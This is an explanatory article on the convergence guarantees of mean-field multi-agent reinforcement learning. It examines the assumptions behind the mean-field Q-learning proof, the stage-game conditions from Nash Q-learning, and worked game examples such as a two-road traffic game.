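# Convergence guarantees for mean-field multi-agent reinforcement learning: which assumptions they need

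## Learning among many agents, and two ways to use an average

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers can each learn, by trial and error, to act well in a shared environment. Its applications include robot swarms, traffic, financial trading and online ad bidding. Most of its algorithms work with a handful of agents but fail with hundreds. Mean-field methods, which borrow an idea from statistical physics, replace the many other agents that each agent faces with a single average. Whether learning then converges, and to what, depends on assumptions that differ greatly between versions of the idea.

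The vocabulary comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward at every step. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Later rewards are usually discounted by a constant factor per step. Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the best policy from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities.

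A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process to several agents, with rewards and the next state depending on everyone's actions. The formal change is small, since the single action and the single reward each become a list with one entry per agent (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). If all the other agents hold their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and an optimal policy for that process is a best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

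During training every agent is learning, so no agent's policy stays fixed. An agent that treats the others as part of its environment therefore faces an environment that keeps changing, and the convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning no longer applies. One remedy is to give each agent a Q-function over joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with 10 actions each have 100 joint actions, while 100 such agents have 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is too many values to store in a table or learn from experience. Computation is also an obstacle. Even for two players with a modest payoff table, finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and researchers widely believe that no efficient general algorithm exists for these problems.

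### Two routes around the joint action

In many large systems, only the number of agents taking each action matters to any one agent. A driver, for example, cares how many cars are on the road, not which ones. There are two quite different ways to use this fact.

One way to use an average keeps the number of agents finite. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) proposed mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q), in which each agent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-function of the state, its action and the average action of its neighbours. With 10 possible actions, that average is a list of 10 fractions, each giving the share of neighbours who chose one action. For an agent with 99 neighbours there are about 3.9 × 10¹² such lists, against 10⁹⁹ combinations of individual actions, and a neural network needs only the 10 fractions as input to represent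 the neighbours' actions. Garrido-Merchán classes the replacement of individual actions by their average as a modelling choice, not a limit theorem. The replacement does not by itself ensure that the simplified game has the same solutions as the original.

The other route lets the number of agents go to infinity and solves the limiting system instead. Lasry and Lions, and around the same time Huang, Malhamé and Caines, founded this theory in the mid-2000s, mostly for continuous time. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) sets out the discrete-time form that is closest to reinforcement learning. The agents must be interchangeable, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They must also affect one another only through the mean field, which is the distribution of states, or of states and actions,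 across the population. In the limit, a single agent's choice leaves that distribution unchanged, and individual randomness averages out, much as in the law of large numbers. The problem then reduces to one representative agent facing one distribution, and its size does not depend on the number of agents.

Two kinds of problem have such a limit. If the agents are self-interested, the limit is a mean-field game (MFG). If they cooperate and share one objective across the whole population, it is a mean-field control (MFC) problem. According to *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), the competitive case reduces to a fixed-point equation and the cooperative case to a single-agent decision problem, which is high-dimensional because its state is an entire distribution. The solutions differ as well. Garrido-Merchán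 gives the example of a network with two roads. On the first, each driver's cost equals the share of all drivers who use it, and on the second the cost is always 1. Selfish drivers all take the first road, at a cost of 1 each, whereas a planner would send half of them each way and lower the average cost to 3/4.

According to the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most mean-field learning algorithms address the mean-field game, which needs a new definition of "equilibrium."

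### Equilibrium in the limit

Write μ for the mean field and J(π, μ) for the expected total reward of one agent that uses policy π while the population is distributed as μ. (In a game that unfolds over time, μ stands for the whole sequence of distributions.) A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that meets two conditions:

- Optimality: no policy earns more than π against μ.
- Consistency: μ is the mean field that arises when everyone uses π.

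Each condition is manageable on its own. An agent can find an optimal policy for any guess at μ by solving a Markov decision process, and one can work out the crowd that any policy produces. Meeting both conditions at once is difficult because the best policy against a guessed crowd will generally produce a different crowd.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. If μ(π) denotes the mean field that arises when everyone uses π, then

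Expl(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, μ(π)) − J(π, μ(π)).

Exploitability is the most that one agent can gain by deviating while the population stays as it is. It is never negative. A policy is an equilibrium if and only if its exploitability is zero (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024, *Learning in Mean Field Games*).

The two-road game illustrates these definitions. Each of N drivers chooses once between road A and road B, without seeing the others' choices. A driver's reward is minus the share of drivers on the chosen road, with a further 1/4 subtracted for road B. Since there is no state, a policy is just a probability of taking A.

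With eight drivers, five on A and three on B, the cost of road A is 5/8 and the cost of road B is 3/8 + 1/4, which is also 5/8. A driver who moved from A to B would raise the share on B to 4/8 and face a cost of 3/4. A driver who moved from B to A would raise the share on A to 6/8 and also face a cost of 3/4. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Switching is worse partly because the driver adds 1/8 to the share on the road they join. With N drivers that addition is 1/N, and in a continuum of drivers it is zero.

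With a continuum of drivers, let x be the share on road A. Road A then has cost x, and road B has cost (1 − x) + 1/4, or 5/4 − x. If x is below 5/8, A has the lower cost and the only best response is to take A, but if everyone took A, x would be 1. If x is above 5/8, B has the lower cost, and by the same reasoning x would have to be 0. The only equilibrium is therefore x = 5/8, where both roads have cost 5/8.

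The consistency condition is needed here to single out one policy. When 5/8 of the population takes A, both roads are equally good, so every policy is a best response. Only the policy of taking A with probability 5/8 reproduces that split.

Exploitability is just as easy to compute away from equilibrium. If everyone takes A, each driver has a cost of 1, while a lone deviator to B would have a cost of 1/4, so the exploitability is 3/4. If the drivers split evenly, A costs 1/2 and B costs 3/4. The average cost is then 5/8, the same as in equilibrium, but a driver who switched to taking A for certain would have a cost of 1/2, so the exploitability is 1/8. Exploitability therefore measures the incentive to deviate, not how well the population is doing.

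### Four questions, and a claim about them

A theorem called a "convergence guarantee" may show that an equilibrium exists, that it is unique, that a given algorithm reaches it, or that the solution works well for a finite population. In the two-road game, the short calculation above established the first two together. In general, an equilibrium can exist without being unique, and proving existence and uniqueness requires different assumptions.

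Proving that an equilibrium exists requires the weakest assumptions. A stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions always has at least one Nash equilibrium in policies that do not change over time. This result goes back to the 1960s. For mean-field games in discrete time over a finite horizon, Guo and Laurière prove existence assuming only continuity, meaning that small changes in the mean field cause only small changes in rewards and transition probabilities. Such proofs do not give a way to find the equilibrium.

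Guaranteeing that an equilibrium is unique requires further assumptions. Guo and Laurière describe a herd avoiding predators, in which each animal is safest where the others are. If several places are equally good, the herd can gather at any of them, and each gathering is a separate equilibrium. To rule this out, they assume monotonicity, roughly that agents dislike crowds. A contraction condition is an alternative that guarantees both existence and uniqueness, but Guo and Laurière call it restrictive. When there are several equilibria, knowing that an algorithm has converged to one of them doesn't tell us which one, and agents that learn separately may be heading for different ones.

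A claim that an algorithm converges should specify what converges and what information the algorithm is given. The current policy may converge (last-iterate convergence), or only an average over past policies may. The algorithm may be given the rewards and transition probabilities, or it may have to estimate them from samples. Even if the equilibrium is unique, an algorithm can circle around it forever.

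The remaining question concerns the finite population, which is usually the one of practical interest. Laurière and colleagues distinguish two ways to connect it to the mean-field limit. One is to show that the equilibria of games with more and more players approach the mean-field equilibrium. The other is to show that the mean-field equilibrium policy, when each of N players uses it, is an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error shrinks as N grows. They regard the second as generally easier to establish, and it does not require the N-player game to have an exact equilibrium. A mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it approximates the finite game well and can be computed in practice. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) therefore treats these two properties separately, using "relevant" for the quality of the approximation and "tractable" for how hard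 the equilibrium is to compute. For MF-Q, the population is finite from the start, so the fourth question becomes how much averaging neighbours' actions distorts the Q-values.

The two routes are often said to need very different assumptions, most directly by Cui and colleagues. They write that mean-field approximations applied directly to a finite number of agents are either limited to cooperative problems or require "very strong assumptions" for a proof of convergence. They give this as a reason to study limiting systems, for which "milder technical assumptions" are available. Their example is the convergence proof for MF-Q, and Yang and colleagues also describe their main assumption in that proof as a strong constraint.

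The other half of the claim is harder to assess, because the survey does not specify what the milder assumptions are sufficient for. Continuity is a mild assumption, but it only guarantees existence. Cui and colleagues also report that the most straightforward algorithm for mean-field games, which repeatedly computes a best response to the previous policy, tends to fail in discrete time, and that the conditions under which it provably works are hard to verify. The limit also assumes a very large population of interchangeable agents, which is not covered by the word "technical". MF-Q allows each agent its own rewards, although its averaging step also relies on neighbours being fairly alike. A fair test of the claim therefore considers the four questions separately for both routes, and compares assumptions only where they give the same guarantee.

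## Mean-field Q-learning and its convergence proof

Yang and colleagues derive the Q-function that MF-Q uses from the Q-function over joint actions, give a rule for learning it, and offer a proof that the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The derivation introduces an approximation error that does not appear in the proof, and one step of the proof conflicts with one of its assumptions.

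### From joint actions to an average

Consider one agent with n neighbours. Let a be its own action and b₁, …, bₙ the actions of the neighbours. Each bₖ is a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen action and 0 everywhere else, so the average b̄ is a list of the shares of neighbours choosing each action. The derivation begins by assuming that the neighbours affect the agent's prospects one at a time:

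Q(s, a, b₁, …, bₙ) = (1/n) Σₖ q(s, a, bₖ).

The function q gives the value of the agent's action paired with a single neighbour's action. The two-road game has this form because each additional driver on a road adds the same 1/N to its cost. If a road's cost rose with the square of its traffic, the game would not have this form, because the effect of each driver would depend on how many others were on the road.

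The next step replaces each bₖ by the average. Write bₖ = b̄ + δₖ, where δₖ is the neighbour's deviation from the average, and expand q around b̄ by Taylor's theorem:

q(s, a, bₖ) = q(s, a, b̄) + ∇q(s, a, b̄) · δₖ + ½Rₖ.

Here ∇q is the gradient of q with respect to the neighbour's action, and the remainder Rₖ depends on the second derivatives. The gradient is the same for every neighbour and the deviations add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes when we average over the neighbours. This leaves q(s, a, b̄) plus half the average remainder, which MF-Q drops.

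Yang and colleagues bound the error by assuming that q is M-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two points. The absolute value of Rₖ is then at most M times the squared length of δₖ. That squared length never exceeds 2, so every remainder lies in the interval [−2M, 2M], and the error in Q is at most M.

This bound does not depend on the number of neighbours, and a larger neighbourhood need not make the error smaller. The average squared length of the deviations equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If the neighbours split evenly between two actions, this is 1/2, whether there are 10 neighbours or 10,000. If q also curves upwards, with second derivative M in every direction, the error is M/4 in both cases. The remainders in this example all have the same sign, so they do not cancel as Yang and colleagues expect when neighbours are alike.

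The law of large numbers makes the average action more predictable as the population grows, but it does not bring individual actions closer to that average, contrary to the argument in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A driver who must take either A or B is equally far from a half-and-half average whether the crowd is large or small. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) instead tie the error to the average deviation, and reduce it by sorting neighbours into types with a separate average for each. *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025), which also groups agents, still has a bound of the form [−2K, 2K]. A different kind of argument gives errors that do shrink with the population. In *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024) compared games between finite coalitions with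 their infinite limit. Given smooth dependence on the population and strong enough discounting, they bounded the gain from deviating by a constant divided by √N, where N is the size of the smallest coalition.

With discrete actions, though, the averaging step is more accurate than the Taylor expansion suggests. A neighbour cannot take half of road A, so q has a meaning only at whole actions, and we can choose its values in between. If we interpolate linearly, M is zero and q at the average action exactly equals the average of q. More generally, MF-Q loses nothing if the Q-value depends only on how many neighbours take each action, even if that dependence is nonlinear. It loses relevant information when the Q-value also depends on which neighbour takes which action. In a battle, for example, an attack by the nearest soldier may have quite different consequences from an attack by one further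 away. Because Q-values include future rewards, such differences can matter even where the immediate reward depends only on the counts.

### The learning rule

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. MF-Q then moves its estimate part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a, b̄) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b̄) + α [r + γ v(s′)].

The learning rate α sets the step size, and γ is the discount factor. The mean-field value v(s′) is the agent's expected Q-value in the next state if it and its neighbours follow their current policies.

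Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent chooses up or down, and its reward is the number of its four neighbours that made the same choice, minus 2. The game has no later states, so the target is the reward. For an agent that matches all four neighbours, with a current estimate of 0.82 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94. The estimate approaches 2 if the update is repeated enough times.

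To turn Q-values into a policy, MF-Q uses a softmax:

π(a | s, b̄) = exp(Q(s, a, b̄)/T) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′, b̄)/T).

When the temperature T is high, the agent chooses all actions with almost equal probability, and when T is near zero, it almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The formula in the 2018 paper has a minus sign before Q, which would favour the actions with the lowest Q-values. Subramanian and colleagues use a plus sign in their algorithm, as does *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

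An agent needs the average action of its neighbours to choose its own action, but the neighbours are choosing at the same time. MF-Q therefore gives each agent the previous average. The agents respond to it, their responses form a new average, and the process repeats. The proof depends critically on whether this process settles down.

### What the theorem assumes

The convergence theorem applies to games with finitely many states and to Q-values stored separately for each case, as in a table. It requires learning rates that add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum; 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is an example. The main assumptions are:

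- Exploration and bounded rewards: training visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and no reward exceeds a fixed constant in size.
- Greedy limit: agents never stop exploring, but their policies become greedy in the limit, with all the probability on actions that have the highest Q-value. For a softmax policy, this means that T falls to zero.
- Stage-game condition: at every time and in every state during training, the stage game has a Nash equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point.

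A stage game is the one-shot game in which the agents' current Q-values at a state serve as the payoffs. Write Uⱼ(πⱼ, π₋ⱼ) for agent j's expected payoff when it uses πⱼ and the others use π₋ⱼ, and mark equilibrium policies with a star. At a global optimum every agent receives its highest possible payoff at once, so Uⱼ(π*) ≥ Uⱼ(π) for every agent j and every joint policy π. A saddle point satisfies two inequalities for every agent:

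Uⱼ(π*ⱼ, π*₋ⱼ) ≥ Uⱼ(πⱼ, π*₋ⱼ) for every πⱼ,

Uⱼ(π*ⱼ, π*₋ⱼ) ≤ Uⱼ(π*ⱼ, π₋ⱼ) for every π₋ⱼ.

The upper inequality is the ordinary Nash condition. The lower one also requires that an agent who keeps to its equilibrium policy does no worse when the others depart from theirs.

Yang and colleagues write agent j's policy on the right of the lower inequality without a star, which looks like a misprint. If that policy could be anything, the two inequalities together would force every action of the agent to earn the same payoff against the equilibrium. The condition comes from Nash Q-learning, an earlier algorithm that Hu and Wellman (2003) presented in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Shao and colleagues restate the condition with only the other players deviating, and the MF-Q proof uses it in this form.

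The stage-game condition applies to every game that the changing Q-values produce, not only the one at the end of training. Nobody can check it from the original rewards and transition probabilities. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already made this objection to Nash Q-learning, noting that one cannot predict whether the condition will keep holding during learning.

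### How the proof runs

The proof compares MF-Q with Nash Q-learning. At each step, Nash Q-learning finds a Nash equilibrium of the current stage game and uses its value, v_Nash, where MF-Q uses v. This defines the Nash operator, which maps one set of Q-functions to the next. Under the stage-game condition, the operator is a contraction with factor γ, and its fixed point Q* consists of the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. Yang and colleagues take this result from Hu and Wellman. An earlier version of it had a gap, which *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* identified and repaired with stronger assumptions.

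The distance between the MF-Q target and Q* splits into two parts:

[r + γ v_Nash(s′) − Q*] + γ [v(s′) − v_Nash(s′)].

The left-hand part is the error that Nash Q-learning would make. Because of the contraction, its expected size is at most γ times the current distance between the Q-values and Q*. The right-hand part is the error added by using mean-field values without solving the stage game. If this added error tends to zero, a standard theorem on stochastic approximation completes the proof. Under this theorem, noisy updates of this kind converge with probability 1 when the expected error contracts up to a vanishing term, the variance of the noise does not grow too quickly and the learning rates are suitable.

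The new part of the proof shows that the mean-field value v approaches the Nash value v_Nash. Yang and colleagues first show that v_Nash is unambiguous, because all global optima of a stage game give an agent the same payoff, and so do all saddle points. They then rely on a proposition that the softmax response is a contraction, and conclude that v approaches v_Nash because the agents are alike.

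The proof leaves out the Taylor remainders, which are the error from averaging, and treats a function of the average action as though it were the joint Q-function. The theorem can therefore guarantee exact Nash values only in games where averaging introduces no error. If v stayed up to ε away from v_Nash, the same contraction argument would bring the Q-values only to within γε/(1 − γ) of Q*. This bound is 19ε at a discount factor of 0.95, the value used in the battle experiments below.

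### A response that must be both flat and greedy

Appendix D of the paper contains the proof that the softmax response is a contraction. It takes an agent with two actions and assumes that switching between them changes the Q-value by at most K. The response then shrinks distances by a factor of K/(2T), so the argument needs T > K/2. In other words, the temperature must be high enough to keep the response fairly flat. (The proposition itself asks for a "sufficiently low temperature β", but β is the inverse of the temperature.)

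The greedy-limit assumption requires T to fall to zero, so for any fixed K above zero, T eventually drops below K/2 and the proposition no longer applies.

Shrinking K along with T would not help. If T stays above K/2, the two Q-values differ by less than 2T, so the softmax formula gives the better action a probability below 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, whereas a greedy agent would take it every time. The two requirements are compatible in the long run only if the agent is indifferent between its actions.

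Appendix D also holds the average action fixed and varies only the agent's own action. In MF-Q, the policies change with the average action, which then changes with the policies. A contraction in the agent's own action does not establish that this loop converges.

In a two-agent game, for example, each agent chooses up or down, and each receives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Matching gives both agents their highest possible payoff, so the stage-game condition holds with a Nash value of 1. In this game K is 1, and if each agent applies the softmax rule to the other's last probability of choosing up, the whole loop is a contraction for T above 1/2. Both agents end up choosing up with probability 1/2, so they match half the time and each has a value of 1/2. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't the optimal one that the theorem needs.

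At lower temperatures the agents may settle on matching almost every time, or they may never settle. If one starts with up and the other with down, and each responds almost greedily to the other's last policy, they keep swapping actions. Random exploration can break this pattern or restart it.

The game also shows that proving convergence of the Q-values does not prove last-iterate convergence of the policies. If the agents play only once, their Q-values converge to the rewards, whatever happens to their policies. If the game repeats, a persistent shortfall in v(s′) also feeds back into the Q-values.

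As it stands, the proof does not establish that the mean-field values approach the Nash values, though the theorem may still be true. The condition T > K/2 is sufficient for a contraction but not necessary for convergence, and a different argument might close the gap. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports similar behavior in the infinite-population limit, where a softmax iteration converged more slowly as the temperature fell and finally cycled. Even so, *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites convergence of the MF-Q policy as proven.

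### The 2018 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q on three problems, along with MF-AC, a version that trains a separate neural network for the policy. They used neural networks instead of a table of Q-values in the Gaussian squeeze and the battle game, so the theorem does not directly cover those runs.

In the Gaussian squeeze, each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and all of them try to maximise the same function of the total x:

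G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)²/200²).

The comparison methods were independent Q-learning, two modifications of it that favour actions that have earned good rewards in the past, and a multi-agent actor-critic method. With 100 agents, every method did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC learned good allocations, with MF-Q learning faster, while the other four methods failed to learn.

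The test with 100 agents is less informative than it looks, because random play is almost optimal from the start. An agent that picks at random contributes 4.5 on average, so 100 of them total about 450, and G reaches its maximum near 445. With 500 agents, random play totals about 2,250, where G is practically zero, and the agents must learn to pick much lower numbers with hardly any reward to guide them. The success of the mean-field methods in the larger tests is therefore much stronger evidence that they can handle many agents.

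Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, using 400 spins on a 20 × 20 grid. Each spin pointed up or down and received a higher reward when it agreed with its nearest neighbours. They compared MF-Q with a conventional Monte Carlo simulation by measuring the order parameter, which is the difference between the numbers of up and down spins divided by the total. The two curves nearly coincided across a range of temperatures. In both, the spins tended to align at a temperature of 0.9, and order broke down at about 1.2. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had solved the Ising model with model-free reinforcement learning. But the simulation describes random behaviour at a positive temperature, whereas the theorem concerns policies that become greedy. The agreement between the curves is therefore evidence that MF-Q can reproduce that random behaviour,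 but little evidence that it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

The battle game set two armies of 64 agents against each other on a grid. An agent earned 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one. It lost 0.005 for each move, and 0.1 for attacking an empty square or being attacked. Each method trained against itself for 2,000 rounds and then fought the others for another 2,000. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic method. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so the average action was not the only thing that mattered. The ranking stayed the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

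Yang and colleagues remark that the stage-game condition "appears not to be a necessary condition" for convergence in practice. Two of their three problems can hardly test this, because both have a global optimum, at least once the Q-values are close to the true rewards. In the Gaussian squeeze, all agents share one objective. In the Ising model, which they ran without an external magnetic field, full alignment gives every spin its highest reward.

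The battle is a better candidate, since the armies' interests conflict. But the paper doesn't report checking whether the stage games in training broke the condition. The exploration rate in the Q-learning runs also stopped falling at 0.05, so the runs never reached the greedy limit. And a high winning rate shows that a policy beats particular opponents, but not that it meets the requirement for a Nash equilibrium that no alternative policy would do better against it. Measuring exploitability would have tested that requirement more directly.

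A single run that converges while violating the condition shows that the condition isn't necessary, but not that convergence is reliable without it. Shao and colleagues likewise found that their own version of Nash Q-learning seemed to work well in practice when the condition failed. Yang and colleagues describe their experience as consistent with Hu and Wellman's, but the earlier results were more mixed. Hu and Wellman ran Nash Q-learning on two two-player grid games, both with stage games that violated the condition. Learning always converged in the game with a unique equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the other, which had three.

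## Why the finite-agent proof needs so strong an assumption

The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning depends on the fact that if no entry in a table of Q-values changes by more than ε, the largest entry for each state changes by at most ε. Discounting multiplies that change by γ, so every update brings any two tables closer together, and repeated updates lead to a single fixed point. Nash Q-learning replaces the maximum with the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and that payoff can change sharply even when the Q-values change only slightly.

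Suppose two agents each choose up or down and get nothing unless they match. If both choose up, the first agent gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose down, the payoffs are swapped. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the first agent's "Nash value" could be 2 or 1. A rule for choosing between them doesn't help much. If the agents always pick the equilibrium with the higher total payoff, a bonus of 0.01 on one outcome or the other determines which they pick. Two payoff tables that differ by only 0.01 then give the first agent values that differ by 1, and a discount factor of 0.95 only reduces that difference to 0.95. The agents may also pick different equilibria for their updates, which can make learning diverge, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

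An agent's equilibrium value can jump even when the equilibrium is unique. One agent may be almost indifferent between left and right while its choice determines another agent's payoff. If the first slightly prefers left, the second gets 10, and if the first slightly prefers right, the second gets 0. Each game has exactly one equilibrium, but a tiny change in the first agent's payoffs changes the second's value by 10.

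The agents also cannot wait until learning is over to choose an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso point out that the equilibrium chosen in one state affects the values of all the states that lead to it, and that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Two cases in which the value cannot jump

The stage-game condition works because it makes each agent's value depend on that agent's payoffs alone.

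At every global optimum, an agent's value is the largest entry in its own payoff table, so the fact about maxima applies again.

At a saddle point, the two inequalities given earlier make an agent's equilibrium payoff the most that it can guarantee itself:

vⱼ = max over πⱼ of min over π₋ⱼ of Uⱼ(πⱼ, π₋ⱼ).

The right-hand side is a single number, so all saddle points give agent j the same value. If no payoff changes by more than ε, the guarantee changes by at most ε.

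The two kinds of equilibrium can have different values in the same game. In the matching game from the previous section, matching is a global optimum worth 1, but choosing at random with equal probability is a saddle point worth 1/2, because an agent that does so gets 1/2 on average whatever the other does. If an algorithm used the optimum one time and the saddle point another time, the value would change abruptly even if the payoffs stayed the same.

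Hu and Wellman (1998) introduced Nash Q-learning in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their convergence proof had the gap mentioned earlier, which Bowling showed two years later with a counterexample in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the condition is that either every stage game met in training has a global optimum or every one has a saddle point, and that the agents always update at an equilibrium of that kind. Yang and colleagues apply the "either … or" to each stage game, so their wording could also allow the kind to vary from one stage game to the next.

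Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two cases into update rules. Friend-Q uses the largest entry in the agent's own table of joint actions, and Foe-Q uses the payoff that the agent can guarantee itself. Neither rule requires an agent to know the others' Q-values. Both updates are contractions in any game, so the Q-values converge given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. The stage-game condition affects only whether they converge to Nash values, and it needs to hold only at the fixed point, not throughout training. This argument does not apply to MF-Q, because its mean-field value is an average over the agents' current policies rather than a maximum or a guaranteed payoff.

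The condition is still very restrictive. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, found it hard to think of natural cases beyond zero-sum games, which always have a saddle point, and games in which all agents have the same payoffs, which always have a global optimum. They add that when there are several optimal equilibria, agents with correct Q-values still need outside help to settle on the same one. Nor can the condition be safely checked from immediate rewards alone. *Decentralized Learning for Stochastic Games* (2023) points out that stage-game payoffs also include later rewards, so a stage game can be of any type even if the immediate rewards are zero-sum.

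### Eight drivers on two roads

The two-road game with eight drivers has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. Suppose the same drivers play it every day. Once learning has settled, each driver's Q-values are the day's rewards plus a constant for future rewards. This constant doesn't change the equilibria or whether the game meets the stage-game condition.

The five–three split is an equilibrium in which everyone pays 5/8. It is not a global optimum, because a driver alone on A would pay only 1/8. No other outcome is a global optimum, since eight drivers cannot each be alone on A. The five–three split is not a saddle point either, because a driver who stays on A would pay 1 if all the others took A too.

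There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each driver takes A with probability 9/14. A driver then expects 4.5 of the other seven on A and 2.5 on B. The expected cost is 5.5/8 on A and 3.5/8 + 1/4 on B. Both equal 11/16, a little more than in the five–three split. If the other seven all moved to A, the remaining driver's expected cost would rise from about 0.69 to 0.78, so this isn't a saddle point either.

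In other equilibria the drivers' costs differ. For example, four drivers can always take A and two always take B, while the remaining two each toss a coin. The expected cost is 11/16 for the two who toss coins and 5/8 for the other six. A driver's Nash value therefore depends on the equilibrium and on the driver's strategy in it.

The game has no saddle points. Each extra driver on A raises the cost of A and lowers the cost of B by the same amount, so a driver who takes each road with probability 1/2 has an average cost of 11/16 whatever the others do. No other policy guarantees a cost that low, so at a saddle point all eight drivers would have to choose this way. But then A would cost 9/16 on average and B 13/16, and any driver would do better by always taking A.

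Adding more drivers doesn't make the condition hold. With N drivers, the cost in the symmetric equilibrium is 5/8 + 1/(2N), which approaches 5/8 as N grows. But for every N, the other drivers can still raise the cost for a driver on A to 1. The condition therefore fails even when the ambiguity it is meant to remove has almost disappeared in these equilibria.

If all Q-values start at zero, the condition holds at first because every agent values all outcomes equally. It fails later, as the Q-values approach the true rewards.

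### Correct Q-values may not be enough

Even when a stochastic game has only one equilibrium in stationary policies, the game's Q-values may not reveal it. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with a two-player, two-state game. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Whoever is choosing can keep the turn or send it to the other player. Keeping the turn earns the chooser 1. Player 2 gets 3 whenever player 1 sends, and player 1 gets 3 whenever player 2 keeps. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 3/4.

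If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send. Player 1 would then rather keep. That makes player 2 want to keep too, and player 1 then wants to send again. The players therefore have to randomise. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

At this equilibrium, keeping and sending both have a Q-value of 4 for the player choosing. These equal values don't determine the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12, which must keep the *other* player indifferent. A softmax policy computed from these Q-values would send half the time at any temperature, which is not an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy. They suggest that storing state values alongside the Q-values might avoid the problem, but they knew of no algorithm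 that did so.

The game also shows how jumps in value can prevent convergence. Value iteration repeats the Nash update with known rewards and transitions. If all values start at zero, both players keep in the first round. Player 1 switches to sending in the second round, and player 2 does the same in the third, which cuts player 1's value in state 2 from 5.25 to about 1.69. In the fourth round player 1 goes back to keeping. When the values start at zero, no rule for selecting stage-game equilibria makes them converge to those of the stationary equilibrium.

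This failure also rules out the looser reading of the stage-game condition. In each state, only one player chooses, and only between two options. The chooser's preferred option is a global optimum if it is also better for the other player, and a saddle point if it is worse. Every stage game therefore has one or the other, but State 1 changes from a saddle point in the first round of the iteration to a global optimum in the second.

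In games of this type, value iteration can instead find what Zinkevich and colleagues call a cyclic equilibrium. The players rotate through a fixed sequence of policies, and no player gains by deviating at any point in the cycle. They proved that value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium in every such game if the update always selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee may recommend actions to the players.

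The researchers also tested randomly generated games in which both players move at once. With 10 states and 3 actions per player, none of the eight update rules they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games, whereas the highest-total rule found a cycle about 99% of the time. At least one rule converged in the other 74%, which fits Yang and colleagues' remark that learning often converges without the stage-game condition. But a failure rate of one in four is too high to treat the condition as a mere formality.

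### Other conditions for finitely many agents

The eight drivers do have a convergence guarantee, but a different one from MF-Q's. From any starting split, drivers who switch one at a time to a road with a lower cost reach the five–three split in at most five moves. This makes their game weakly acyclic, meaning that from any starting point, some sequence of individual improvements leads to an equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel, in *Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015), developed algorithms for such games that require each agent to observe only the state and its own costs and actions. The agents need not know that others exist, and their policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

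Their approach treats each complete deterministic policy as one move in a one-shot game, as *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) explains, so it doesn't need a Nash value for every stage game it encounters. But it can find only equilibria without randomisation. Zero-sum games may have no such equilibrium, and the keep-or-send game has none.

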